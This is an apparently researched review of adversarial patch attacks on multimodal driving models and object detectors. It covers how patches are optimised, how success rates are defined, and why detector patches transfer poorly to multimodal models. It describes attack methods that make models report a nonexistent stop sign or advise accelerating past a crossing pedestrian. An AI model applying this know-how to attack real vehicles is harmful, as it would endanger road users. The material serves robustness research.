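# Adversarial patch attacks on multimodal language models in autonomous driving

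## What are adversarial patches and multimodal driving models?

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers one region of a scene, with colours optimised to make a computer vision model err. It can be a sticker, a poster or a picture on a digital billboard. Earlier attacks altered every pixel of an image file by an amount too small to notice. A patch changes only one region, which makes it plausible outside the laboratory. An attacker who cannot access a car's software may still be able to put a patch up beside the road.

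A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Since 2023, researchers have trained such models to describe road scenes and recommend what a car should do next. Adversarial patches are older than these driving models, and researchers first studied them on vision systems with quite different designs.

### One camera image, two routes

In a conventional driving stack, each frame from the forward camera goes first to an object detector, a network that returns boxes with class labels and confidence scores. One such detector, YOLOv2, reduces the frame to a grid 32 times coarser than the input and predicts five boxes in each cell, so an input of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a score for every object class, and an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object. The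 software then discards candidates that score below a threshold. For a street with a parked van and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the remaining boxes might be one van and one person.

A tracker then links these boxes with boxes from earlier frames to record the pedestrian's past positions and estimate their speed. A prediction module uses this record to project the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path for the car that avoids it. Engineers build and tune these modules separately, and errors in one module carry into the next, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, the planner cannot steer around them unless another sensor supplies one.

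In a multimodal model, by contrast, a vision encoder cuts the same frame into small squares and turns each square into a vector called a visual token. Vision researchers also call these squares patches, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. Many models use a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The ViT-L/14 version uses squares 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 tokens. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for the square over the pedestrian's legs depends partly on the rest of the street.

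The tokens then commonly reach the language model through either a projector or cross-attention. A projector is a small network that converts each image vector into the format of the language model's own word vectors. In the Omni-L model from *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), features from several cameras pass through a projector and enter the language model alongside the words of the question. *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-attention. It first condenses the output of a CLIP encoder with a module called a perceiver resampler, then feeds the result into the language model through extra layers between the existing ones. This design comes from Flamingo, which kept both the vision model and the language model frozen and trained only the parts that connect them (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

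What comes out depends on the last stage. Hu and colleagues write the whole system as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

where *x* is everything the model receives at time *t* (images, instructions, the car's own speed), *F* is the multimodal model and *H* is the part that turns its internal state into an action. In the simplest case *H* is just the language model's usual text output, and the action is a phrase such as "turn left". Other designs regress steering and throttle values directly, choose among candidate trajectories, or generate a trajectory by refining noise.

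Many driving models produce intermediate answers before a final trajectory. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) chains five questions about which objects matter, what they may do, which actions are safe, what the car should do, and exactly where it should go. Each answer goes into the prompt for later questions. The fourth answer reduces the decision to one of five speeds and one of five steering directions, and the fifth turns it into waypoints. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) follows much the same order. It takes one front-camera image and 1.5 seconds of the car's motion, names the critical objects, writes an explanation of about 100 words, picks a behaviour, and predicts four seconds of trajectory. An early mistake can therefore spread through the text to later steps in these models too.

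Dolphins needed 1.34 seconds per answer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres in that time. This delay is one reason some designers have the language model give slow, high-level guidance while a faster planner produces the path. Others connect the model directly to the controls, at least in simulation. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a driving benchmark, a controller queries the model as an online service and applies its decisions to a simulated car four times a second.

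### Driving models and general models with a driving prompt

Researchers apply multimodal models to road scenes either by fine-tuning them on driving data or by prompting general models. Four fine-tuned research models recur in the work on patches. DriveLM is based on BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, and its training data includes 4,871 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, with about 91 questions and answers per frame. Dolphins is based on OpenFlamingo and was trained on about 32,000 examples, each containing a driving video, an instruction and an answer. OmniDrive adds questions about what would happen if the car did something else, such as accelerating into a left turn. LeapVAD combines a vision-language model with two language models, a small one and GPT-4, and keeps a growing memory of its mistakes.

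Fine-tuning changes some parts of a model more than others, which affects what an attacker can obtain. Ma and colleagues left the CLIP encoder in Dolphins frozen, so anyone who downloads the same version of CLIP has the exact encoder that Dolphins uses to process images. Wang and colleagues adjusted the encoder in OmniDrive during training, though at a low learning rate, so a public copy only approximates it.

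Researchers can instead show a road scene to a general model such as GPT-4o and ask, for example, whether the car should brake, accelerate, turn or go straight. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested their patches on twelve general models this way in *PhysPatch*. They excluded Dolphins and DriveLM because they judged both to be overfitted to narrow datasets. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. The two studies have no target model in common, so a result from one is weak evidence about the systems in the other.

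### What a patch does to an image

In an image file, adding a patch is simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues write the patched image as

$$I_{adv} = I \odot (1 - M) + \delta \odot M$$

Here *I* is the original image, *M* is a mask of the same size filled with zeros and ones, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern *δ* replaces the original pixels where *M* is 1 and leaves them unchanged where *M* is 0. The mask therefore determines the patch's position and shape, and *δ* determines its content. In the experiments, the frames measure 1600 by 900 pixels and the patch covers about 1% of the frame, the area of a 120 by 120 pixel square.

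The equation does not specify how strange *δ* may look. An attacker can allow any colours or set a perturbation budget, which is the most that any pixel may differ from the original. Guo and colleagues set a budget of 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so their patch is closer to a faint tint over the existing image than to an opaque sticker. Many older patches had no such limit.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave the technique its name. They printed a sticker and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, an image classifier, had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence; with the sticker present it answered "toaster" with 99%. The pattern solves

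$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where *A* pastes the patch *p* into an image *x* at location *l* after a transformation *t*, such as a rotation, and *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants. The expectation runs over many images, places and transformations (a version of what researchers call expectation over transformation), which is why one patch works in scenes that its makers never saw. Their explanation was that a classifier has to give a single label to a picture with several things in it. It learns to pick the most salient thing, and the patch is more salient than any real object. On that view a detector ought to report a toaster where the sticker lies and still find everything else, and this is what they expected.

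In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. A classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. The classifier worked on cropped images of signs, so it never had to find the sign in the street. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such signs did not fool standard detectors at the time. Attacks soon fooled detectors too, and Eykholt and colleagues already mentioned an extension of their method to the detector YOLO.

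Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made the classic detector patch, which hides people from YOLOv2, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current version of the patch onto each person it found, and ran it again. They then took the highest objectness score in the image, traced back through the network how each pixel of the patch had contributed to it, and changed the pixels slightly to lower it, leaving the detector unchanged. After many rounds, the boxes around a person tend to score below the threshold, so the software discards them and the person is missing from the output. The same method can hide a stop sign.

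With the patch, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had found without it, at a threshold of 0.4. With a patch of random noise it found 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost. The result also depended heavily on which score the patch was trained to lower. Lowering only the score for the class "person" left 78% of people detected, because the optimisation tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One patch trained to lower both scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one.

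### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

A targeted attack aims for a wrong output chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from a given answer. A targeted attacker minimises the loss for the chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attacker maximises the loss for the right one. If the model writes sentences, the target can be a sentence. Fernandez and colleagues optimised one patch to make the model advise accelerating because the road is clear, and scored each answer by how close its meaning was to that advice.

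How an attacker designs the patch depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. Thys and colleagues used this approach. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has two main options.

The attacker can optimise the patch on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model under attack. Guo and colleagues used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. They adjusted the patch until CLIP's vectors for the road scene resembled its vectors for a target image, such as a picture of a stop sign, and then tried the patched scenes on GPT-4o and the other models.

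An attacker can also send the model queries with slightly different patches, keeping the changes that bring its answers closer to the goal. Fernandez and colleagues tried two candidates along each of 20 random directions and repeated this 150 times, which by their count comes to about 6,000 queries per patch. Sending that many queries to a passing car would be hard, but an attacker could send them to a model that anyone can download or rent. The three driving models in the study are open-source, so the researchers could have used gradients, but they worked without them to imitate an attacker who faces a closed system. They also assume that the attacker does not know which model a given car runs and controls only a roadside advertising panel.

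### What an attack success rate counts

Most papers summarize their results with an attack success rate, the share of images or frames in which the model gives the wrong output that the study counts. Studies define that output differently, which changes the rate. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is crossing, and a model answers questions about ten frames. A patch is meant to make the model report a nonexistent stop sign. The model mentions the sign in six frames, and in four of those it advises braking because of the sign. In another frame, it overlooks the pedestrian and advises accelerating. Its answers for the other three frames are correct.

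| What counts as success | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 7 of 10 frames | 70% |
| The model reports the false stop sign | 6 of 10 frames | 60% |
| The model advises braking because of the sign | 4 of 10 frames | 40% |
| The model advises accelerating | 1 of 10 frames | 10% |
| At least one wrong answer during the approach | 1 of 1 approach | 100% |

Published definitions of success differ just as much. Guo and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each answer with the target description and count a success when the similarity reaches 0.5. For driving decisions they raise the threshold to 0.7, and the action must follow explicitly from the false object. Fernandez and colleagues count the frames in which the model recommends the targeted unsafe action, which in their crosswalk scenario is to keep going. A car that brakes for an imaginary stop sign therefore counts as a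 success only under Guo and colleagues' definition. Because the definitions differ, the 40.3% that Guo and colleagues report for GPT-4o and the 76.0% that Fernandez and colleagues report for Dolphins don't show that fine-tuned models are easier to fool. Even for the same patch on Dolphins, Fernandez and colleagues also report a frame-level figure of 82.3%.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because models make mistakes on untouched images and any large object in view may distract them. Fernandez and colleagues recorded runs without a patch to see how often the models gave unsafe advice anyway. A plain or random control patch of the same size in the same place separates the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of having any patch there. Brown and colleagues used a stricter control than noise by pasting in a photograph of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less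 often than the patch did.

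## Do patches made for object detectors fail on multimodal models?

Most published patch attacks target object detectors. If these attacks had no effect on multimodal models, a carmaker could avoid a well-studied threat just by changing the kind of model that processes the camera image. In the abstract of *PhysPatch*, Guo and colleagues come close to saying they have no effect. They write that detector methods "perform poorly when transferred to MLLM-based systems", which they attribute to the models' "more complex architectures and strong reasoning capabilities".

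Transfer can mean two things here. An attacker can show a multimodal model a finished patch, such as the printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from YOLOv2. Or the attacker can reuse only the method (the loss and the rules for size and shape) on a different model, which produces a different pattern. This section is about whether finished patches still work, but much of the evidence comes from reusing the method.

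### The comparison in *PhysPatch*

Guo and colleagues took the first frame of each of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes and removed the eight that already showed a stop sign, which left 992. They optimised a patch for each frame to make a model report a stop sign that wasn't there. They asked twelve general models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. On the untouched frames, the success rate was 0.0% for every model. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models and five of the nine methods they compared.

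| Model | IAP | DAPatch | AttackVLM | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 5.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 30.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 33.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 34.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 14.5 |

The claim is based on two older patch methods, IAP and DAPatch. Across all twelve models, IAP reached between 0.1% and 5.0%, and DAPatch between 0.3% and 8.8%. Results were similar when GPT-4o had to choose the car's next action. It acted on the imaginary sign in 1.5% of frames with IAP, 1.7% with DAPatch and 37.4% with PhysPatch. All twelve models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

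### What the two older methods were for

The I in IAP stands for infrared. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, developed the method to hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras. (Guo and colleagues cite a journal version from 2024.) A thermal camera records heat, so printed colours are no use against it. Wei and colleagues instead cut out a piece of aerogel, an insulating material, and stuck it on the person, where it appears in the image as an area of almost uniform grey. The material fixes the grey value, which leaves no pattern to optimise. The method adjusts only the mask *M*, and so only the patch's shape and position, to minimise

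$$\max_i s_i + \lambda_1 L_{binary}(M) + \lambda_2 L_{agg}(M)$$

Here max *sᵢ* is the highest confidence score the detector gives any box. *L_binary* pushes the mask's values towards zero or one and keeps the patch small. *L_agg* favors pixels that clump together, so that the shape can be cut out with scissors. The two λ weights set the balance between the terms. In front of a real thermal camera, these patches defeated pedestrian and vehicle detectors more than 90% of the time.

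DAPatch was designed to attack image classifiers, not object detectors. In *Shape Matters*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs and German traffic signs. The patch begins as a circle, which the software stores as a centre with rays around it. The optimiser then changes the lengths of the rays and the colours inside them together. Chen and colleagues assumed full access to each classifier and let the patch take any colour. With less than 1% of the image covered, they report a success rate of 80.9% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with the same basic layout as one of the CLIP encoders that Guo and colleagues used as surrogates. Guo and colleagues also list DAPatch among attacks on classifiers in the related-work section of *PhysPatch*, but in the appendix they describe it as originally developed for object detection.

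To compare the methods on equal terms, Guo and colleagues replaced each method's original loss with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They computed it on the same three CLIP encoders they used for PhysPatch. Each method then had 300 rounds to match a picture of a stop sign, with the same patch size and 16-step pixel budget as PhysPatch. This is a reasonable way to compare optimisation methods, but no detector was involved in the test, so the low scores don't show how a patch trained on a detector affects a multimodal model.

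The pixel budget matters too. Chen and colleagues assumed an opaque patch, while Guo and colleagues found that their own success rates rose as they loosened the budget from 4 steps to 64. It is unclear what the budget applied to for IAP, since the original method never changes the fill. On FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images, the IAP images scored 26.34, while the other eight methods scored between 3.59 and 8.60. The IAP patches may therefore have been closer to a flat grey shape than to a faint tint.

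Even an unmodified detector patch would probably have scored close to zero in this comparison, because the patch that Thys and colleagues made hides people, and Guo and colleagues counted reports of stop signs that weren't there. If the patch had caused GPT-4o to overlook a pedestrian, they would have recorded a failed attack.

The gap between 2% and 40% seems to depend more on how a method matches CLIP's vectors than on whether it was designed for detectors. Among the other methods compared, AttackVLM, a 2023 attack on vision-language models, did no better than DAPatch, with 1.7% on GPT-4o and at most 8.3% on any model. FOA-Attack and M-Attack, newer attacks on multimodal models, normally alter the whole image, but they still reached 34.3% and 29.4% on GPT-4o when Guo and colleagues confined them to a fixed square. In their introduction, Guo and colleagues similarly blame the older methods'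 basic optimisation procedure or their failure to optimise the content at all.

The study's data give little support to the idea that reasoning protects the models. QVQ-Plus, one of the four reasoning models tested, reported the false stop sign more often than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The rates were 1.1% for QVQ-Plus and 0.1% for GPT-4.1 with IAP, 1.8% and 0.3% with DAPatch, and 29.2% and 26.1% with PhysPatch.

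### An old recipe on new models

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion, that patches do transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Most older detectors use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, like the CLIP encoders in many multimodal models, work with visual tokens. Cools and colleagues fine-tuned four vision transformers to decide whether an image contains a person, and their patches made the models miss people in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases.

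However, they carried over only a method, DAP, which makes patches that fool convolutional person detectors even when the fabric creases. They replaced its detection loss with the transformer's probability for "person" and optimised a patch on each transformer for between 3,024 and 5,328 steps. Every success rate they report is therefore for a patch made with full access to the model it attacked. Their introduction mentions a YOLOv5 baseline, but they report no result for a YOLOv5 patch on a transformer. They show a patch transferring between models in only one photograph, and that patch was made for a Google transformer rather than a detector. It cut a second Google transformer's confidence that a person was present from 99.35% to 30.28%.

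The figures are hard to interpret even as white-box results. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image at random positions, so some probably hid the person completely. Cools and colleagues did not measure this effect with a plain or random control patch, and they list that comparison as future work. One of the four models, DINOv3, also missed 31% of the people in the test set without any patch, after fine-tuning.

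The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Guo and colleagues used older methods to make patches on CLIP and then attacked other models, while Cools and colleagues used an older method to make patches on the same model they attacked. That difference could by itself explain why one group reports failure and the other success, though the patches also differed greatly in size and visibility.

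### Shirts that no longer work

The closest thing to a test of finished patches was a by-product of other work. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, needed photographs of people on which to put the new patches they were training on eleven models. They took some from AdvT-Shirt-1K, a set of 1,131 photographs of people wearing adversarial T-shirts in nine designs. Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) published the set in *BadPatch* to help others train and test defences.

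Wang and colleagues made each design by starting with an ordinary picture and finding the internal code from which an image generator would reproduce it. They then adjusted this code to lower a detector's confidence that a person was present, limiting the adjustment so that the picture stayed recognisable. They printed the designs on shirts and photographed people wearing them, so the photographs include any changes to the pattern caused by the printer, fabric and camera.

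Liang and colleagues treated these photographs as ordinary pictures of people because, they said, the shirts had no effect on the models they were testing. Their baseline figures, measured before they added any patches of their own, support this. They asked each model to draw a box around the person and counted the box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

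The check used 41 photographs. All six detectors, including YOLO11s and YOLO26s, found everybody, as did three of the five small multimodal models. Of the other two, InternVL3-2B missed once (97.6%) and MiniCPM-V 4.6 missed twice (95.1%). MiniCPM-V did no better on ordinary photographs, where it found 94.8% of people in one collection and 83.0% in another.

The shirts had no more effect on multimodal models than on newer detectors, so the multimodal models' resistance is hard to attribute to their reasoning or language ability. The same photographs could be attacked with new patches that Liang and colleagues trained on InternVL3-2B itself. These patches made the model miss every person it could still find when a plain grey square was used instead.

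The evidence is thin, however. Liang and colleagues did not run an older detector on the 41 photographs, so nobody knows whether the shirts would have fooled their original targets in those pictures. A crease or an awkward angle might have spoiled the pattern for any model. Liang and colleagues say the shirts were optimised against older detectors but don't name them. Wang and colleagues attacked detectors from YOLOv3 to YOLOv12s in their experiments, and YOLOv12s is not obviously older than YOLO11s. The sample is also small. Even a perfect score on 41 photographs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and more if photographs of the same shirt tend to succeed or fail together.

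The task was also easier than driving, because prompts such as "Locate the person" imply that there is a person to find, while a driving model has to decide whether to brake without that hint. The multimodal models in the study were small, with 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters, and none was a driving model.

### Transfer between models that produce no text

Patches also fail to transfer between ordinary vision models, which suggests that the failure is not specific to multimodal models. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, pavement, car and so on. They trained a separate patch on each of seven models, six convolutional networks and one transformer (SegFormer). They pasted each patch into the centre of the image,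 where it covered about 2% of the area. They then tested every patch on every model, along with a patch of random noise.

The scores below are mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. A score of 1 is perfect. The third column gives the lowest score with any of the six patches made for other models.

| Model under attack | Random noise patch | Worst patch made for another model | Patch made for this model |
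|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.8982 | 0.7914 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.8619 | 0.8613 | 0.7316 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.8652 | 0.8629 | 0.7791 |
| ICNet | 0.6555 | 0.6538 | 0.6204 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7110 | 0.7115 | 0.6505 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6844 | 0.6844 | 0.2991 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 0.8118 | 0.8097 | 0.4491 |

Patches made for convolutional networks left SegFormer's score between 0.8097 and 0.8111, practically the same as with random noise, whereas a patch made for SegFormer cut it almost in half. The patches transferred just as badly between convolutional networks, even between the small, medium and large versions of PIDNet, so the SegFormer result doesn't show that transformers are immune to patches made for convolutional networks. Patches lowered the scores of models they were not made for by at most 0.0023, while the smallest drop on a patch's own model was 0.0351, about fifteen times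 as much.

Shekhar and colleagues did not design their patches to transfer, and they always pasted them at the same size in the same place, which may have encouraged patterns that suit only one network. The difference between segmentation and detection could also matter. Their patch sat in the middle of the scene and had to change labels elsewhere, while a detector patch usually sits on the object it is meant to hide.

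Attackers have had more success transferring patches between detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that patches made on a single detector transfer poorly. Their method, AdvAD, trains one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts the weight of each detector during training. SSD was the only detector in their main test that the patch had not been trained on. They pasted the patch onto objects in the COCO photographs and measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. SSD scored 56.89 with a plain grey patch and 32.08 with the AdvAD patch.

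However, a rival patch trained on YOLOv5 alone had already lowered SSD's score to 37.47. Compared with grey patches, it lowered YOLOv5's score by about 34 points, SSD's by 19 and Faster R-CNN's by 13. The patch was therefore considerably weaker against the two detectors it wasn't trained on, but still effective.

Training on two detectors did not always help. When Zhu and colleagues trained a patch on YOLOv5 and SSD together, Faster R-CNN scored 33.87, slightly better than its 33.57 with the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone. The two patches came from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the view that a patch must be trained on several detectors to transfer at all.

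Some of that partial transfer might extend to multimodal models. A brief search found no study that tested unchanged detector-trained patches on current multimodal models in road scenes, and the shirt photographs remain the closest substitute. A direct test would be fairly simple to run on image files. Researchers could paste a published patch onto pedestrians in driving frames and confirm that it still hides them from the detector it was made for. They could then ask a multimodal model what is in the car's path, and repeat the question with grey and random patches of the same size.

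## Why do detector patches transfer poorly?

A patch lowers a particular number inside one model, and it can only work on a second model if the changes that lower this number also disturb something the second model uses. Guo and colleagues attribute poor transfer to complex architectures and strong reasoning, but they did not test either explanation. Their ablations removed parts of their own method, which lowered its success rate on GPT-4o from 40.3% to between 37.5% and 38.8%. Other studies have tested some of the possible causes separately, mostly with faint noise over the whole image instead of patches.

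### What each patch lowers

Liang and colleagues wrote the losses for three kinds of model in a common form. They trained each patch to minimise

$$L = L_s + 0.01\,L_{nps} + 0.01\,L_{tv}$$

Here *L_nps* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and *L_tv* penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Both terms are the same for every model, but *L_s*, the quantity the patch suppresses, depends on how the model produces its output.

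| Kind of model | *L_s* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set detector, with a fixed list of classes | $\max_k z_k$ | The highest confidence that any candidate box *k* contains a person |
| Open-vocabulary detector, which takes class names as text | $\max_k \mathrm{sim}(r_k, t)$ | The best match between the vector of any image region *r_k* and the vector *t* for "person" |
| Multimodal model | $\log p_\theta(b \mid q)$ | The log-probability that the model, given the prompt *q*, produces the token *b* that opens the person's box |

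A driving model that gives advice in words may never produce a box. An attacker with access to its weights would work on the likelihood of a whole answer *y* to an image *x*, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, q) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, q)$$

Each term depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written. A detector's person score depends only on the image.

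Suppose a patch on a pedestrian's jacket lowers a detector's highest score from 0.82 to 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards the box, and the pedestrian disappears from the output. Now suppose a multimodal model is about to name what is in the car's path, and the same patch lowers the probability of the word "pedestrian" from 0.82 to 0.41. If the next most likely word is "cyclist" at 0.25, a model that always picks the most likely word still writes "pedestrian". The word only has to be more probable than the alternatives, not above a fixed threshold. The example also overstates the patch's likely effect on the model, because nobody optimised the patch to lower the probability of that word.

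The detector's half of the example is realistic. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed clothing designed to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above the street. In their physical tests, YOLOv5's average confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%, and the attack succeeded 74.8% of the time.

Detectors differ in how much a patch's success depends on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues kept their patches fixed and lowered the threshold to 0.1. The failure rate of Grounding DINO Base, an open-vocabulary detector, fell to 3.6%, from 54.9% at its usual threshold of 0.3, so the detector was still producing nearly all the missing boxes, but with lower scores. A threshold that low also lets in more false boxes. YOLO11s still failed on 67.2% of images, down from 78.3% at 0.5. A patch that only just pushes a score below the threshold may change the underlying features very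 little, which would leave little to transfer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether such patches transfer worse.

### Different tasks and features

Detectors learn to place boxes, while CLIP learns to match whole pictures with captions. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating the effect of the task in *One Object, Multiple Lies*. They attacked Florence-2, which uses the same weights to write captions or detect objects, depending on the instruction. On 3,000 photographs, they tried to make it mistake one object for another, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle. They added noise to the whole image, with a budget of 16 steps, and changed only the loss.

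Noise optimised for detection succeeded on 82.7% of images when Florence-2 detected objects and on 45.1% when it wrote captions. Noise optimised for captions succeeded on 93.5% of captions but only 24.1% of detections. Without an attack, both rates were at most 0.2%. Switching from detection to captioning cut the detection attack's success rate by almost half, though part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a caption counted as a success only if it named the false object and left out the real one. The change of task alone cannot explain a fall to nearly zero.

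Transfer was much worse between two models with different weights. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) compared CLIP with DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from it. Noise generated using DenseCLIP cut DenseCLIP's detection score from 24.0 to 0.0, but CLIP's accuracy at picking the right caption fell only from 46.24% to 42.08%. Noise generated using CLIP cut CLIP's accuracy to 0.1% but left DenseCLIP's detection score at 20.3.

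Both models used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as their vision encoder, so a change from convolution to attention cannot explain the result. However, DenseCLIP has both altered weights and extra components for drawing boxes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise overfits to features needed for boxes. They also report that the gradients for the two tasks often point in different directions, so detection dominates when an attacker adds the losses together. Their evidence for this is mixed, since jointly optimised noise lowered CLIP's caption matching by 15.7% in one table and by 0.0% in another.

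An attacker can overcome this conflict by optimising one image to fool both models. When Liu and colleagues optimised noise on DenseCLIP and then added a smaller amount optimised on CLIP, the detection score fell by 78.8% and caption matching by 99.5%.

Detectors and multimodal models may also respond to different features. Among the patches that Liang and colleagues trained, those made for detectors contain fine, high-frequency patterns, while those made for multimodal models contain shapes that resemble text. This evidence is limited to how eleven patches look, but it fits the idea that a detector patch disturbs features that matter less to a multimodal model.

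### Convolution and attention

The move from convolution to attention may explain some of the poor transfer, but patches also fail to transfer without that change, as Shekhar and colleagues found between the three sizes of PIDNet.

Huang and colleagues found similarly mixed results among detectors. A patch made on YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 87.05% of the time. Patches made on YOLO models hid people from Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time, although all these models are convolutional. Patches made on Deformable DETR, which includes a transformer, had success rates of 74.10% to 74.67% on YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models had rates of 16.19% to 61.90% on Deformable DETR.

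These results warrant some caution. Deformable DETR has a transformer on top of a ResNet-50, so it is still partly convolutional. Huang and colleagues also report a 79.24% success rate on Faster R-CNN for a pattern they say they made on YOLOv2, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 29.90%. Other researchers have had more success across architectures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), patches remained effective on RT-DETR2, a transformer-based detector not used in the main experiments.

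Newer training and design may matter as much as the type of network. Huang and colleagues tested seven published patches made for YOLOv2 on YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. Six of the patches had hidden people from YOLOv2 in 40.00% to 69.14% of cases, but with those same six, the newer models still found between 92.00% and 98.29% of people. Like the adversarial shirts, these patches largely failed on newer detectors, even with no language model involved.

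Attention does not seem to protect a model from patches made for that model either. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared image classifiers and found that transformers coped better than convolutional networks with natural damage to small squares of the image, because attention could pass over the damaged squares. But the transformers were more vulnerable to adversarial patches, which drew attention towards themselves. No experiment has tested a detector patch on a multimodal model after changing only its encoder from convolution to attention, so the architectural explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

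### The whole scene, context and reasoning

A patch that hides a pedestrian only has to lower the scores of boxes around that pedestrian, but a driving model's advice to brake can also depend on the crosswalk, the traffic light and the car ahead. In the example images that Shekhar and colleagues examined, patches made for convolutional networks mostly changed labels near the patch, while the patch made for SegFormer changed labels in distant parts of the street. A patch trained for a local effect may therefore not affect most of what a driving model uses. Nobody has isolated this cause. Doing so would require two patches for the same model that differ only in whether they target one object or the meaning of the scene.

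Some related evidence comes from whole-image noise. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of two sheep to move its CLIP vector away from that of "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA, a multimodal model, then gave wrong answers about the sheep but still answered questions about other parts of the picture correctly. Similarly, a model that misses a pedestrian might still detect a red light and recommend stopping.

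Text can also help a model cope with an attacked image. Cui and colleagues attacked the image encoders of three multimodal models and tested the models on ScienceQA, a set of science questions that come with written context. The encoders' accuracy at matching images with captions fell below 1%, but the models' accuracy on the questions fell by less than 7%. Some of the questions may be answerable without the picture, so this result probably overstates how well text makes up for a damaged image. More direct evidence is that the models named objects more accurately when the prompt supplied extra context.

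When Cui and colleagues asked only for a caption, the language model added no notable robustness. Under attack, the share of captions that retrieved the correct image description fell from 36.58% to 13.1% for LLaVA and from 37.82% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP. A driving prompt usually contains little information about the particular street, so it is closer to the caption test than to ScienceQA.

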